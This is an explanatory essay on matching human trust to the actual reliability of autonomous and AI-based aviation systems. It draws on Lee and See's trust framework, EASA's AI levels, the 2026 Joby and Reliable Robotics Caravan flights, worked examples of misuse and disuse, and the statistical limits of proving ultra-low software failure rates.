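# Matching trust to trustworthiness in autonomous aviation

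## Trust, trustworthiness and autonomy in aviation

Autonomous aviation is the use of aircraft and air traffic systems that make decisions pilots, controllers and other staff used to make. Autopilots have held altitude and heading for about a century, and airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s. Some newer aircraft can taxi, take off, fly to another airport and land with nobody touching the controls, and engineers now train some software on examples instead of writing out its rules. With old and new systems alike, people must decide how much to depend on the machine before they know how it will behave. Researchers in psychology and engineering study that decision as a question of trust.

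### What trust means

The most commonly used definition of trust in AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), comes from a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because someone who already knows the outcome or has nothing to lose by it doesn't need trust.

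Suppose a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that carries parcels to small airports, is landing automatically on a short runway in a gusty crosswind. A remote pilot supervises it from a hundred miles away. She can let the landing continue or order a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and makes another approach.

Her trust is her willingness to let the system land the aircraft although she cannot be sure of the result and would suffer from a bad one, even if she lost only her job. The system's trustworthiness is how well it lands in that wind. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it would land safely 99 times out of 100 in such gusts and 9,999 times out of 10,000 in calm air. These rates don't depend on who is supervising. Perceived trustworthiness is her belief about these rates, and if she has only ever supervised calm landings, she may well expect the higher rate in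 gusts too. Reliance is her behaviour, which here means not commanding a go-around.

Past results are only one basis for such a belief. Lee and See listed performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its developers built it). The remote pilot might have watched two hundred good landings without knowing how the system estimates the wind or whether its developers considered short runways.

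Writers in the field sometimes conflate these terms. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a talk about fighter aircraft that fly themselves in a dogfight, uses "trustworthiness" both for how well the system performs and for how well people think it performs. Taylor also presents a model by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada in which a user's trust is the user's estimate of the probability that the machine will succeed. That estimate is perceived trustworthiness, which differs from trust because willingness to rely on the machine also depends on the stakes. The remote pilot may put the chance of a safe landing at 99% and accept that risk for parcels, but refuse it for a load of explosives.

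Okamura and Yamada's model also includes the user's own chance of success when doing the task by hand, which helps to explain reliance because people compare a machine with the alternatives. If the Caravan is short of fuel and every other airport has closed, the remote pilot may rely on the system to land even though she doesn't trust it. She may also trust it fully and still order the go-around because the airline requires one above a certain wind speed. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

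Lee and See wrote about individuals. An airline or a regulator has no attitudes in the psychological sense. The nearest equivalent is its willingness to depend on a system, which its managers express in contracts, operating limits and approvals. The same four terms then apply to organisations, as does the question of calibration, i.e. whether trust corresponds to trustworthiness.

### Automation, autonomy and learning

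Automation carries out a specified task in a way that people fixed beforehand. When a pilot sets an autopilot to 5,000 feet, the pilot chooses the altitude and the autopilot carries out that choice. Autonomy lets a system choose its own actions toward a goal, such as taking cargo to Santa Fe, without a person approving each one. The difference is a matter of degree, and it varies between functions of the same aircraft. A Caravan might steer around other traffic by itself but wait for a person before changing its destination.

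Machine learning is separate from autonomy. Engineers can build a highly autonomous aircraft with conventional software, and they can use machine learning in a tool that only offers advice. The word "autonomous" in a company's announcement is therefore no evidence that AI is flying the aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the person who uses it. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, following the agency's 2023 roadmap. The Caravan examples below do not come from EASA.

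| Level | What the AI does | Example on the Caravan |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to a decision | Software sorts and labels the landing camera's recordings for an archive |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Software marks the runway on the remote pilot's screen, and she decides whether to land |
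| 2: human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The system flies the approach and chooses when to go around, while she watches and can overrule it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | The radio link fails, and the system picks an airport and lands there by itself |

The levels differ in who can still catch an error, not in how well the system works. The same runway detector could be at level 1 or level 2, depending on what the engineers connect it to, and a level 3 system may be better or worse at its task than a level 1 system is at its own. At level 1, a wrong marking does harm only if the remote pilot acts on it. At level 2, she has to notice the mistake in time, and EASA warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. At level 3, there may be nobody to notice it. A conventional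 autopilot also acts automatically under a pilot's supervision, but the scheme leaves it out because it covers only AI.

AI needs separate treatment because engineers arrive at its behaviour differently. For a conventional autopilot, they start from a requirement such as holding the selected altitude, divide it into smaller requirements, and write code to meet each one. A much simplified altitude hold might raise the nose by 0.02 degrees for every foot the aircraft is too low, up to a limit of 10 degrees. Anyone who can read that rule can work out before the flight that the nose will rise 4 degrees when the aircraft is 200 feet low and 10 degrees when it is 5,000 feet low.

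No such rule exists for a learned runway detector. Its developers show a neural network thousands of pictures of runways, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it performs well on those pictures. Nobody wrote instructions for wet asphalt at dusk or fresh snow over the markings. The detector will probably cope with such scenes if the training pictures included them. Otherwise, the developers can find out only by testing, and they cannot test every scene. EASA says that the performance of such systems depends heavily on the training and operational data, and that their behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. It adds that they may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates. An update that improves performance on one kind of picture can worsen it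 on another.

A network that has stopped learning normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, but people cannot say in advance which inputs it will handle wrongly. Conventional automation surprises people too, usually when a crew misunderstands which mode it is in, but an engineer can then read the written logic to find out why it acted as it did. An engineer who examines a trained network may find only numbers that do not explain its output.

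### Who decides, and on what

The stakeholders in such a system are the groups that make decisions about it or bear its risks. The front-line operators, who work most closely with it, are pilots, air traffic controllers and remote supervisors. They decide whether to use the system or override it, sometimes within seconds, based on their instruments, the current weather and their memory of earlier flights. Pilots on board risk their own lives, while controllers and remote supervisors risk other people's lives and their own professional licences. An unnecessary override wastes at least some fuel and time, and in a bad case it replaces a sound landing with a worse one.

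An airline takes months to decide whether to buy and operate the system. Its managers look at the manufacturer's figures, the price, demonstrations and what other operators tell them. They can lose aircraft, money and customers if they buy badly, or lose business to a competitor that bought well if they hold back. Sometimes the buyer and seller are connected. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company developing an automatic flight system for the Caravan, also owns a cargo airline with six Caravans and plans to use the system there. Managers at such an airline can see engineering data that an outside customer would have to request, but they also have more reason to judge it favourably.

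Regulators decide whether anyone may use the system, and under which conditions. They can demand documents, test results and audits. EASA suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong. It also suggests that they decide what they can review themselves and what needs an independent assessment. Wrongly approving a system may lead to deaths and a loss of public confidence. People are also harmed when regulators refuse a system that would have prevented accidents, although nobody can identify them.

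An insurer decides whether to cover the operation and at what premium. For ordinary aircraft it can consult decades of claims, but a new system has hardly any. The insurer stands to lose money, and it can charge for that risk. Unlike the other parties, it can therefore do good business with a mediocre system if it has judged the system's quality correctly.

Passengers decide whether to board, and people on the ground decide, so far as they have any choice, whether to live beneath the route. Both groups risk their lives on very little information, most of it from the news, the company's name and what they hear from others. Passengers get a journey in return, but a household under the approach path may get no benefit from the flight and also has to live with the noise.

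So an airline, a regulator and a passenger can disagree about the same Caravan without any of them being unreasonable. They may have seen different evidence, or they may agree on the evidence but stand to lose different things.

### What flies in late 2026

In September 2026 Joby Aviation, a Californian developer of electric air taxis, sent a Caravan with a remote pilot across the United States. *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* (Browning, 2026) reports that it left Concord, California, on 8 September and had reached the Outer Banks of North Carolina by the 16th. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the aircraft covered 3,199 miles, with stops in Phoenix, in Fort Worth and at an air force base in South Carolina. It taxied, took off, navigated and landed automatically. A safety pilot was on board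 throughout, but the company says the pilot made no control inputs.

The term "fully autonomous" needs care here, since Joby Aviation calls its method supervised autonomy in *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026). A remote pilot on the ground is the pilot in command, meaning the person responsible for the flight, and updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. On this trip, the supervision came from as far as 2,323 miles away. Joby credits the aircraft with rerouting around thunderstorms, but the remote pilot is responsible for changes to the flight plan, so it is unclear who chose the new route.

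Other outlets that covered the trip relied on Joby's account. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, took the absence of control inputs from the company's release, and TechSpot's *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (2026) also attributes it to Joby. Daleo (2026), in *Joby Autonomous Caravan Flies Cross-Country Without Pilot Input*, attributes the claim that the flight was a first to the company. The closest thing to outside support concerns earlier flights. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes daily trips between Hawaiian islands in 2025 under remote control from Guam, each with a safety pilot who did not have to intervene. The Air Force was present for that exercise, but as Joby's partner it was not a disinterested observer.

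Komando (2026), in *Look, Ma, no pilot*, told the public that the aircraft had crossed the country "with no pilot on board". This was false, so anyone who formed a view of pilotless flight from that article based it on a false claim.

Even if Joby's account is entirely accurate, the trip did not show how a flight would end without a pilot after a failure that required one, because a pilot sat ready to take over. It also did not test the system with paying passengers. Joby says the aircraft had logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours before the tour. If 800 hours had passed without a serious failure, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 270 hours. Six Caravans each flying two hours a day would reach 270 hours in just over three weeks.

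Reliable Robotics flew its own Caravan at Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October 2026, as part of a US federal trial programme. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), announced the flight, so the evidence that it took place does not come from the company alone. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the FAA did not say how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard. The company had flown a Caravan with nobody aboard once before, in November 2023. According to company details in Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*, that flight lasted about 12 minutes including taxiing, with a remote pilot 50 miles away, observers on the ground and four FAA inspectors present. Unlike Joby's crossing, the 2023 flight had no safety pilot aboard, but it was a single circuit near the airfield.

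Smaller purpose-built aircraft have gone further in this one respect. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) announced a remotely piloted cargo flight by the company Elroy at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana. Popa (2026) reported in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* that the aircraft was uncrewed.

These were demonstrations and tests. The FAA has accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plans, according to Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026). The two sides therefore agree on what the company has to show, but the certification work was still in progress in late October, according to Comoglio's *Reliable Robotics Raises $115M, Valuation Tops $1 Billion* (2026). Electric air taxis are no further along. As of 1 December, none had earned the FAA's type certificate, the formal approval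 of an aircraft's design, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

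## Why trust should match trustworthiness

### From trust to reliance

A remote pilot cannot follow every calculation that a landing system makes, and an airline cannot put an engineer beside every aircraft, so they need another basis for deciding when to rely on the system. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully, and replaces supervision when nobody can watch the system directly. Trust is valuable because of the decisions it leads to, so a pilot who trusts a landing system but never lands with it gains nothing from that trust.

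Relying on a system is worthwhile only where it does better than the alternative, which may be a pilot flying by hand, an older autopilot or a cancelled flight. For example, a system that fails once in 10,000 landings is worth using if the pilot would fail twice in 10,000, but not if the pilot would fail once in 50,000.

More trust therefore helps only up to a point. A pilot who trusts the system more tends to use it in more situations, which helps if the system would outperform her in those added situations and does harm if it would not. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) describes research that found a similar pattern in trust between people. People who trusted too little missed opportunities too often, while people who trusted too much were cheated more. Economic productivity peaked at about 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 for trust in a generic person. That number does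 not apply to aircraft, but it is an example of the best level of trust being high but below the maximum.

People can misjudge their own ability as well as the automation's. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid that was built on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. A pilot with an accurate view of the landing system may still take over too often if she overrates her own landings.

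### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, of the manufacturer Honeywell, named the two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which they say can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See say that over-trust can lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse. Their examples include a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not notice a navigation fault, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. The two errors can also occur together. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) opens with the finding that operators often underuse automated aids and often over-rely on them.

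According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse of automation commonly comes from false alarms, which are frequent when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose that a terrain alarm sounds on 99% of dangerous approaches and 1% of safe ones, and that one approach in 10,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 approaches, it will sound about once when there is danger and about 100 times when there is none. Pilots who notice this may start to ignore the alarm. Any given alarm is probably false, but pilots should still respond if a needless go-around takes ten minutes and ignoring a real warning means losing the aircraft.

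Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will perform. People are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A pilot who misuses a system may have been given a role in which almost anyone would misuse it, so a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness is not always the user's fault.

Okamura and Yamada's model, as Taylor presents it, also expresses over-trust and under-trust as inequalities between the machine's probability of success (P_auto), the user's estimate of that probability (P_trust) and the user's own probability of success by hand (P_man).

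- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto. The user believes that the machine is better, but it is worse.
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto. The user believes that the machine is worse, but it is better.

These definitions count a wrong belief only if it would lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a system lands safely 99% of the time and a pilot flying by hand does so 95% of the time, but she believes the system's rate is 97%. By Okamura and Yamada's definition nothing is wrong, because she should use the system and, given her estimate, she would. By Lee and See's definition she trusts it too little, because any gap between trust and capability counts. The broader definition has a practical advantage, because her error could still mislead someone else. If a colleague who lands safely 98% of the time by hand adopts her estimate, he will fly manually, although the system would be safer.

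### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Researchers have discussed how to match trust to a machine's abilities, or calibrate it, since at least 1987, when the psychologist Bonnie Muir published a model of trust calibration. They have not agreed on one definition of calibration. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early study that defined it as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. A pilot whose airline forces her to use a reliable system would count as well calibrated under that definition, even if she thought the system was dangerous.

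Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and the automation's capabilities. They graph capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below. Trust is an attitude and capability is a rate of success, so the two have no common unit and the graph needs careful interpretation. In practice, one can compare a person's belief about the failure rate with the actual rate, or the person's choices with those that would have led to fewer failures.

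Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in what the system can do produces only a small difference in trust. A remote pilot's trust has poor resolution if she is nearly as willing to let the Caravan land in a gusty crosswind as in calm air, even though it fails far more often in gusts.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Lee and See divide it into functional and temporal specificity. With high functional specificity, the remote pilot trusts the navigation and doubts the runway detector, instead of holding one opinion of the whole aircraft. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when a rain shower reaches the runway and recovers after the shower passes. With low temporal specificity, her trust follows only long-term changes, such as a year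 of better results after a software update.

### An example with invented figures

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real aircraft. A pilot can land by hand or with an automatic system. Of every 100,000 approaches, 80,000 are in clear weather and 20,000 are in bad weather. The system fails once per 100,000 approaches in clear weather, and the pilot fails 4 times. In bad weather, the system fails 21 times per 100,000 approaches and the pilot fails 10 times. There are four simple policies for choosing between the two.

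| Policy | Failures in clear weather | Failures in bad weather | Total per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the system | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Never use the system | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Use it only in clear weather | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Use it only in bad weather | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Whether the system or the pilot lands the aircraft matters in each kind of weather, even though their total failures are nearly equal, at 5.0 for the system and 5.2 for the pilot. A pilot who uses the system in clear weather and flies by hand in bad weather has 2.8 failures, little more than half of either total. Always using the system adds 2.2 failures through misuse in bad weather, and never using it adds 2.4 through disuse in clear weather.

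A pilot might know her own record in each kind of weather but have seen only the system's overall rate of 5 failures per 100,000. That figure is correct, so her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution because she expects the same rate in all weather. She therefore flies by hand in clear weather, where her own rate is 4, and hands over to the system in bad weather, where her own rate is 10. Both choices are wrong, and she ends up with 7.4 failures, the worst result in the table.

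A second pilot believes that the system fails 2 times per 100,000 in clear weather and 22 times in bad weather. Both estimates are too high, and together they imply an average of 6.0, a fifth above the true rate. But she uses the system in clear weather and flies by hand in bad weather, so she has 2.8 failures. Although her trust is slightly too low in both conditions, it is far more useful to her than trust that is exactly right on average.

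The example leaves out many things, such as weather that changes halfway down the approach. It also assumes that the pilot would stay as skilled if she landed by hand only in bad weather, which is doubtful because she would practise less.

### "More trust" as a goal

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a 2013 talk about public life, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". She rejects the common claims that trust has declined, that there should be more of it and that someone should rebuild it. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. Asked whether they trust elementary school teachers, she says, sensible people would reply "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

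In O'Neill's view, people who want to place trust well should judge whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Those who want to be trusted can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it, because trust is for other people to give. Her example is a shop that makes itself vulnerable to its customers by taking back socks without asking questions. An aircraft manufacturer might similarly agree to pay for any landing that its system botches.

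O'Neill was speaking about people and institutions, and it is hard to apply honesty to a runway detector. Devitt suggests that competence belongs to the system, while integrity may matter chiefly in the engineers, designers and company representatives who describe the system to experts such as regulators. A buyer would then ask whether the system lands well in crosswinds and whether the manufacturer was honest about landings that went badly.

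O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that polls that measure people's attitudes, but not whether those attitudes are well placed, offer little or no help to someone deciding whom to trust. She says they do help those who want to influence the people polled, such as political parties and advertisers. An airline could learn from such a poll how many passengers would refuse to board a pilotless aircraft, but not whether they would be right to refuse.

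The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) made a similar objection in their December 2025 joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They complain that regulators have put some effort into creating "trust" or "confidence" in AI. The associations write that fostering trust "as a branding exercise" is inappropriate and will make the systems less effective and less safe. They want trust to result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and they want pilots to neither over-trust nor under-trust a system.

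The approach example supports them on this point. A slogan raises trust equally in all weather, so it cannot help a pilot decide when to take over. It would also raise trust in a bad system as much as in a good one.

The same paper demands that AI only offer options to a pilot, who must choose among them and start any action. This demand does not follow from the case for calibrated trust, and the associations' argument against branding does not depend on it. If the evidence showed that a system chose better than pilots in some situation, matching trust to trustworthiness would be a reason to let it choose. The associations have other reasons for the demand, including who is liable for a shared decision, and their members' jobs depend on whether pilots keep this role.

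### The case for raising trust

Many developers and officials want to increase confidence, and they have a serious argument that safe technology can save lives only if people use it. In a letter to congressional leaders, Reliable Robotics (2024) wrote that automatic landing, taxiing and take-off "are here today" and would prevent the leading causes of fatal aviation accidents. On its website, the company names two of these causes: loss of control in flight, and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) makes a similar argument about cars, saying that drivers' illusion that they are all above average is slowing the adoption of autonomous vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

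The British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2024) lists "fortifying public confidence" in AI-powered systems among the aims of its AI strategy. It also asks how to ensure "adequate trust" in what AI can do, a phrase that suggests a minimum level of trust but no maximum. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, told Aerospace Testing International that AI could greatly improve safety and efficiency but that "trust is critical".

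Under-trust can also perpetuate itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, and then trust and use it even less. For example, a pilot who never lets the system land the aircraft will not see it land well. A developer may reasonably think that encouragement will break the loop.

Disuse does kill people. In the invented example, a fleet whose pilots never used the system would suffer 2.4 avoidable failures per 100,000 approaches. Persuading them to always use it would lower that rate by only 0.2, because misuse in bad weather would cancel most of the gain. Explaining to them where the system works would prevent all 2.4. Raising trust across the board would be right if the system outperformed the pilots in every kind of weather, but we would need evidence to know that it did.

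The harm from delaying automation depends on how dangerous human operation is now. Slotkin's figure reflects the toll of human driving. Airline flying already has a far lower rate of fatal accidents, so the same percentage improvement would save far fewer lives there. Small aircraft have more accidents per flight than airliners, so the argument against delay is stronger for a Caravan. Even so, the letter to Congress described the technology as ready in May 2024, and Reliable Robotics was still working on certification in October 2026. People who held back in between were waiting for evidence that the regulator also wanted.

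Aerospace America's *Companies are in a rush, but FAA advocates "crawl, walk, run"* reports that Ludovic Aron, EASA's representative in the United States, said at a conference panel that social acceptance would come once companies ensured safety and demonstrated it. O'Neill could agree with putting evidence of safety before acceptance, though whether the public responds this way is an empirical question.

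On the same panel, Bob Fox of the American pilots' union ALPA said that passengers should never fly without a pilot, because no design can deal with everything. Pilots cannot deal with everything either, so this reason alone does not settle the question. His argument is stronger if it compares an automatic system with a pilot aboard to the same system alone. If the system is safer with the pilot, then being safer than a pilot flying by hand is not enough to justify removing the pilot.

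### When failure is catastrophic

One may object that matching is too bold when lives are at stake, and that people should trust an aircraft somewhat less than the evidence warrants. This runs together the belief about how often a system fails and the threshold at which someone is prepared to use it. A person who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should use the system when

system's failure rate × harm per system failure < alternative's failure rate × harm per failure of the alternative.

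If any failed landing destroys the aircraft, the harm is the same on both sides and cancels out. In clear weather the system is still the better choice, by 1 to 4, however terrible a crash would be. But suppose the pilot's failures usually damage only the landing gear, while the system's destroy the aircraft and are ten times as bad. The comparison is then 10 to 4, and she should land by hand, even though she still believes that the system fails once per 100,000 approaches.

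High stakes also matter when a safer option costs money. In bad weather, landing by hand is the better of the two choices, with 10 failures per 100,000 landings. If a crash costs $200 million, the expected loss per landing is $20,000, so it is worth paying $15,000 to divert to a sunny airport (ignoring the small risk of landing there). For an empty cargo drone worth $2 million with the same failure rate, the expected loss is $200, so diverting would waste money.

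Caution therefore belongs in the threshold. If a pilot doubles her estimate of the failure rate to be cautious and then also demands a wide safety margin, she counts her caution twice. Her inflated figure would also mislead an insurer or a drone operator who had different stakes and needed the best estimate.

### When nobody knows the true rate

The figures in the example were invented, and nobody has such figures for a new aircraft. Concluding with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 100,000 approaches would take about 300,000 approaches without a failure. It may seem pointless to ask that trust match a quantity no one can observe.

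According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust between people is well-grounded only if the trusted person is trustworthy, but it can sometimes be justified even when that person is not. Similarly, an airline that bought a system after studying good test results had justified trust, even if the system had a hidden flaw that may lead to the loss of an aircraft. If another airline chose a system based on its brochure and the system turned out to be sound, that airline was lucky. Both airlines can reasonably be expected to base their trust on the evidence, including evidence that arrives after the purchase.

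A rough estimate is often enough, because the decision depends only on whether the system is better or worse than the alternative. If tests put the system's bad-weather rate between 15 and 30 per 100,000, a pilot whose own rate is 10 should land by hand, and a more exact figure would not change that. If they put its clear-weather rate between 0.5 and 8, it is unclear whether the system beats her rate of 4. She may then reasonably wait for more data, or use the system only where a failure would do little harm.

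The objection is partly right. Two people who carefully follow the same thin evidence can still reach different levels of trust, and nobody may be able to show which of them is right until the aircraft have flown for years. But we can still show that some trust is misplaced, for example when a pilot trusts an aircraft in gusts because of its record in calm air.

### Whether a little distrust helps

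The third worry is that pilots who fully trust a machine may stop watching it, so perhaps they should trust it a bit less than it deserves. In support of the premise, Lee and See report that people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed failures, whereas people with nothing else to do detected almost all of them.

Distrust can do harm, though, because a suspicious pilot takes over more often as well as watching more closely. Suppose that in the invented example she lands by hand on a quarter of the clear-weather approaches, 20,000 out of 80,000. At her rate of 4 per 100,000, she will fail 0.8 times on average, as many failures as the system would have had on all 80,000. To break even, her extra alertness would have to prevent all of the system's failures on the other 60,000.

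Monitoring the landing system takes some of a pilot's attention away from traffic and fuel, even if she never takes over. Lee and See mention the view that the best monitoring balances this lost attention against the probability of a failure. A pilot who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may therefore be behaving sensibly, even if she one day misses a failure.

It is also unclear whether distrustful people are more alert. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which participants with a stronger general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They call this result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what the machine can do, though they say this needs further study. One experiment cannot establish that trust makes people more vigilant, but this result is a reason not to assume that it makes them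 less vigilant.

Teaching pilots more accurately how reliable a system is seems better than teaching them to trust it less across the board. In another study that Lee and See describe, pilots who knew that a display of predicted aircraft paths was not completely reliable divided their attention appropriately between it and the raw data. An airline can also require some checks no matter how much a pilot trusts the system, such as taking a few seconds at 500 feet to confirm that the aircraft is lined up with the runway.

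## How a system's trustworthiness is established

Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft's systems may fail. The strictest limit is so low that nobody can confirm it by test flying before the aircraft enters service. Engineers use careful development, protective design and, for learned systems, evidence about the training data to fill part of the gap left by testing. The result is a range of plausible failure rates for one version of a system in stated conditions.

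### How rare failures must be

Engineers begin by listing an aircraft's failure conditions, which are the ways its systems can fail and how each failure affects the flight, such as a landing system steering the aircraft off the runway. They then grade each condition by severity. For large airliners, guidance from EASA and the FAA sets a maximum average probability for each grade. Industry standards add a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developer must work.

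| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

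Level E covers failures with no effect on safety. The limit for catastrophic failures is looser for small aircraft such as the Caravan.

The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. This limit is reasonable for a fleet, though it looks extreme for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail this badly.

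The requirement excludes software faults. Engineers can use the records of thousands of similar hydraulic pumps to estimate how often one will break. Software doesn't wear out, and any fault in it is there from the first day. It fails when the aircraft encounters a combination of inputs that triggers the fault. Because these combinations occur unpredictably, software can still be described as having a failure rate, but that rate is much harder to estimate.

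### What testing can show

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to run the system for a long time and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

This probability equals 5% when λT = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. So if the true rate were 3/T or higher, a failure-free run of T hours would happen at most one time in 20. A tester who sees such a run can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

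To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, a tester needs 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log them. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. The same fleet could test the limit for major failures in about five weeks, because that takes only 300,000 hours.

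Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA by a slightly different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight was one in a billion, testers would wait 10 billion hours, on average, to see one. That is 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once.

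Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how far a test should change someone's mind. Under their formula, if a person starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, they should believe it has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. If Joby's Caravan had no serious failure in its 800 automated hours before the tour, the formula gives an even chance of a serious failure in the next 800. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the program must first run for a billion without failing. People with stronger prior opinions can reach high confidence sooner, but most of that confidence then comes from the opinion rather than the test.

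All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, that test flights resemble service, and that testers notice every failure. A software update can suddenly change the failure rate. Ten thousand landings in sunny California provide little evidence of how well a system will land in Alaskan snow. Testers may also record a success when a system misjudges a gust but happens to land safely, which makes the calculated bound on the failure rate too low.

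Developers can't solve this problem by finding and fixing faults until the software is good enough. The faults that cause errors most often show up first, and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs and estimated that one program would need 23 faults removed to reach their target, and that testers would need 340,000 years to find the last of them. Any repair may also introduce a new fault.

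Simulation helps more. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective after 20 years, says that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that grades the results are correct. For example, a million simulated landings in snow are good evidence about a runway detector only if the detector responds to simulated snow as it would to real snow.

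### Careful development

Aviation authorities judge software mostly by how it was developed. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more checks at each higher assurance level. At level A, the highest, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that can affect a decision, and other people must check much of the work. The standard gives no method for calculating a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its statement that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

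Level A software has therefore met demanding rules, but nobody has measured its failure rate at one per billion hours. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is instead evidence that the software contains no relevant fault at all. If there is a 99% chance that a landing program has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 99% chance that such a fault will never crash an aircraft, however long the fleet flies. But Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work, so a figure like 99% is difficult to justify.

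A developer's track record provides only limited evidence that its next system will meet its target. Suppose a company has built ten systems with the same method and all ten met their targets. Under the simple model in the 1993 paper, someone with no other information should put the chance that the eleventh will meet its target at 11 in 12. That chance is far too low to support a claim about billions of hours, and the calculation assumes that people somehow know the first ten met their targets.

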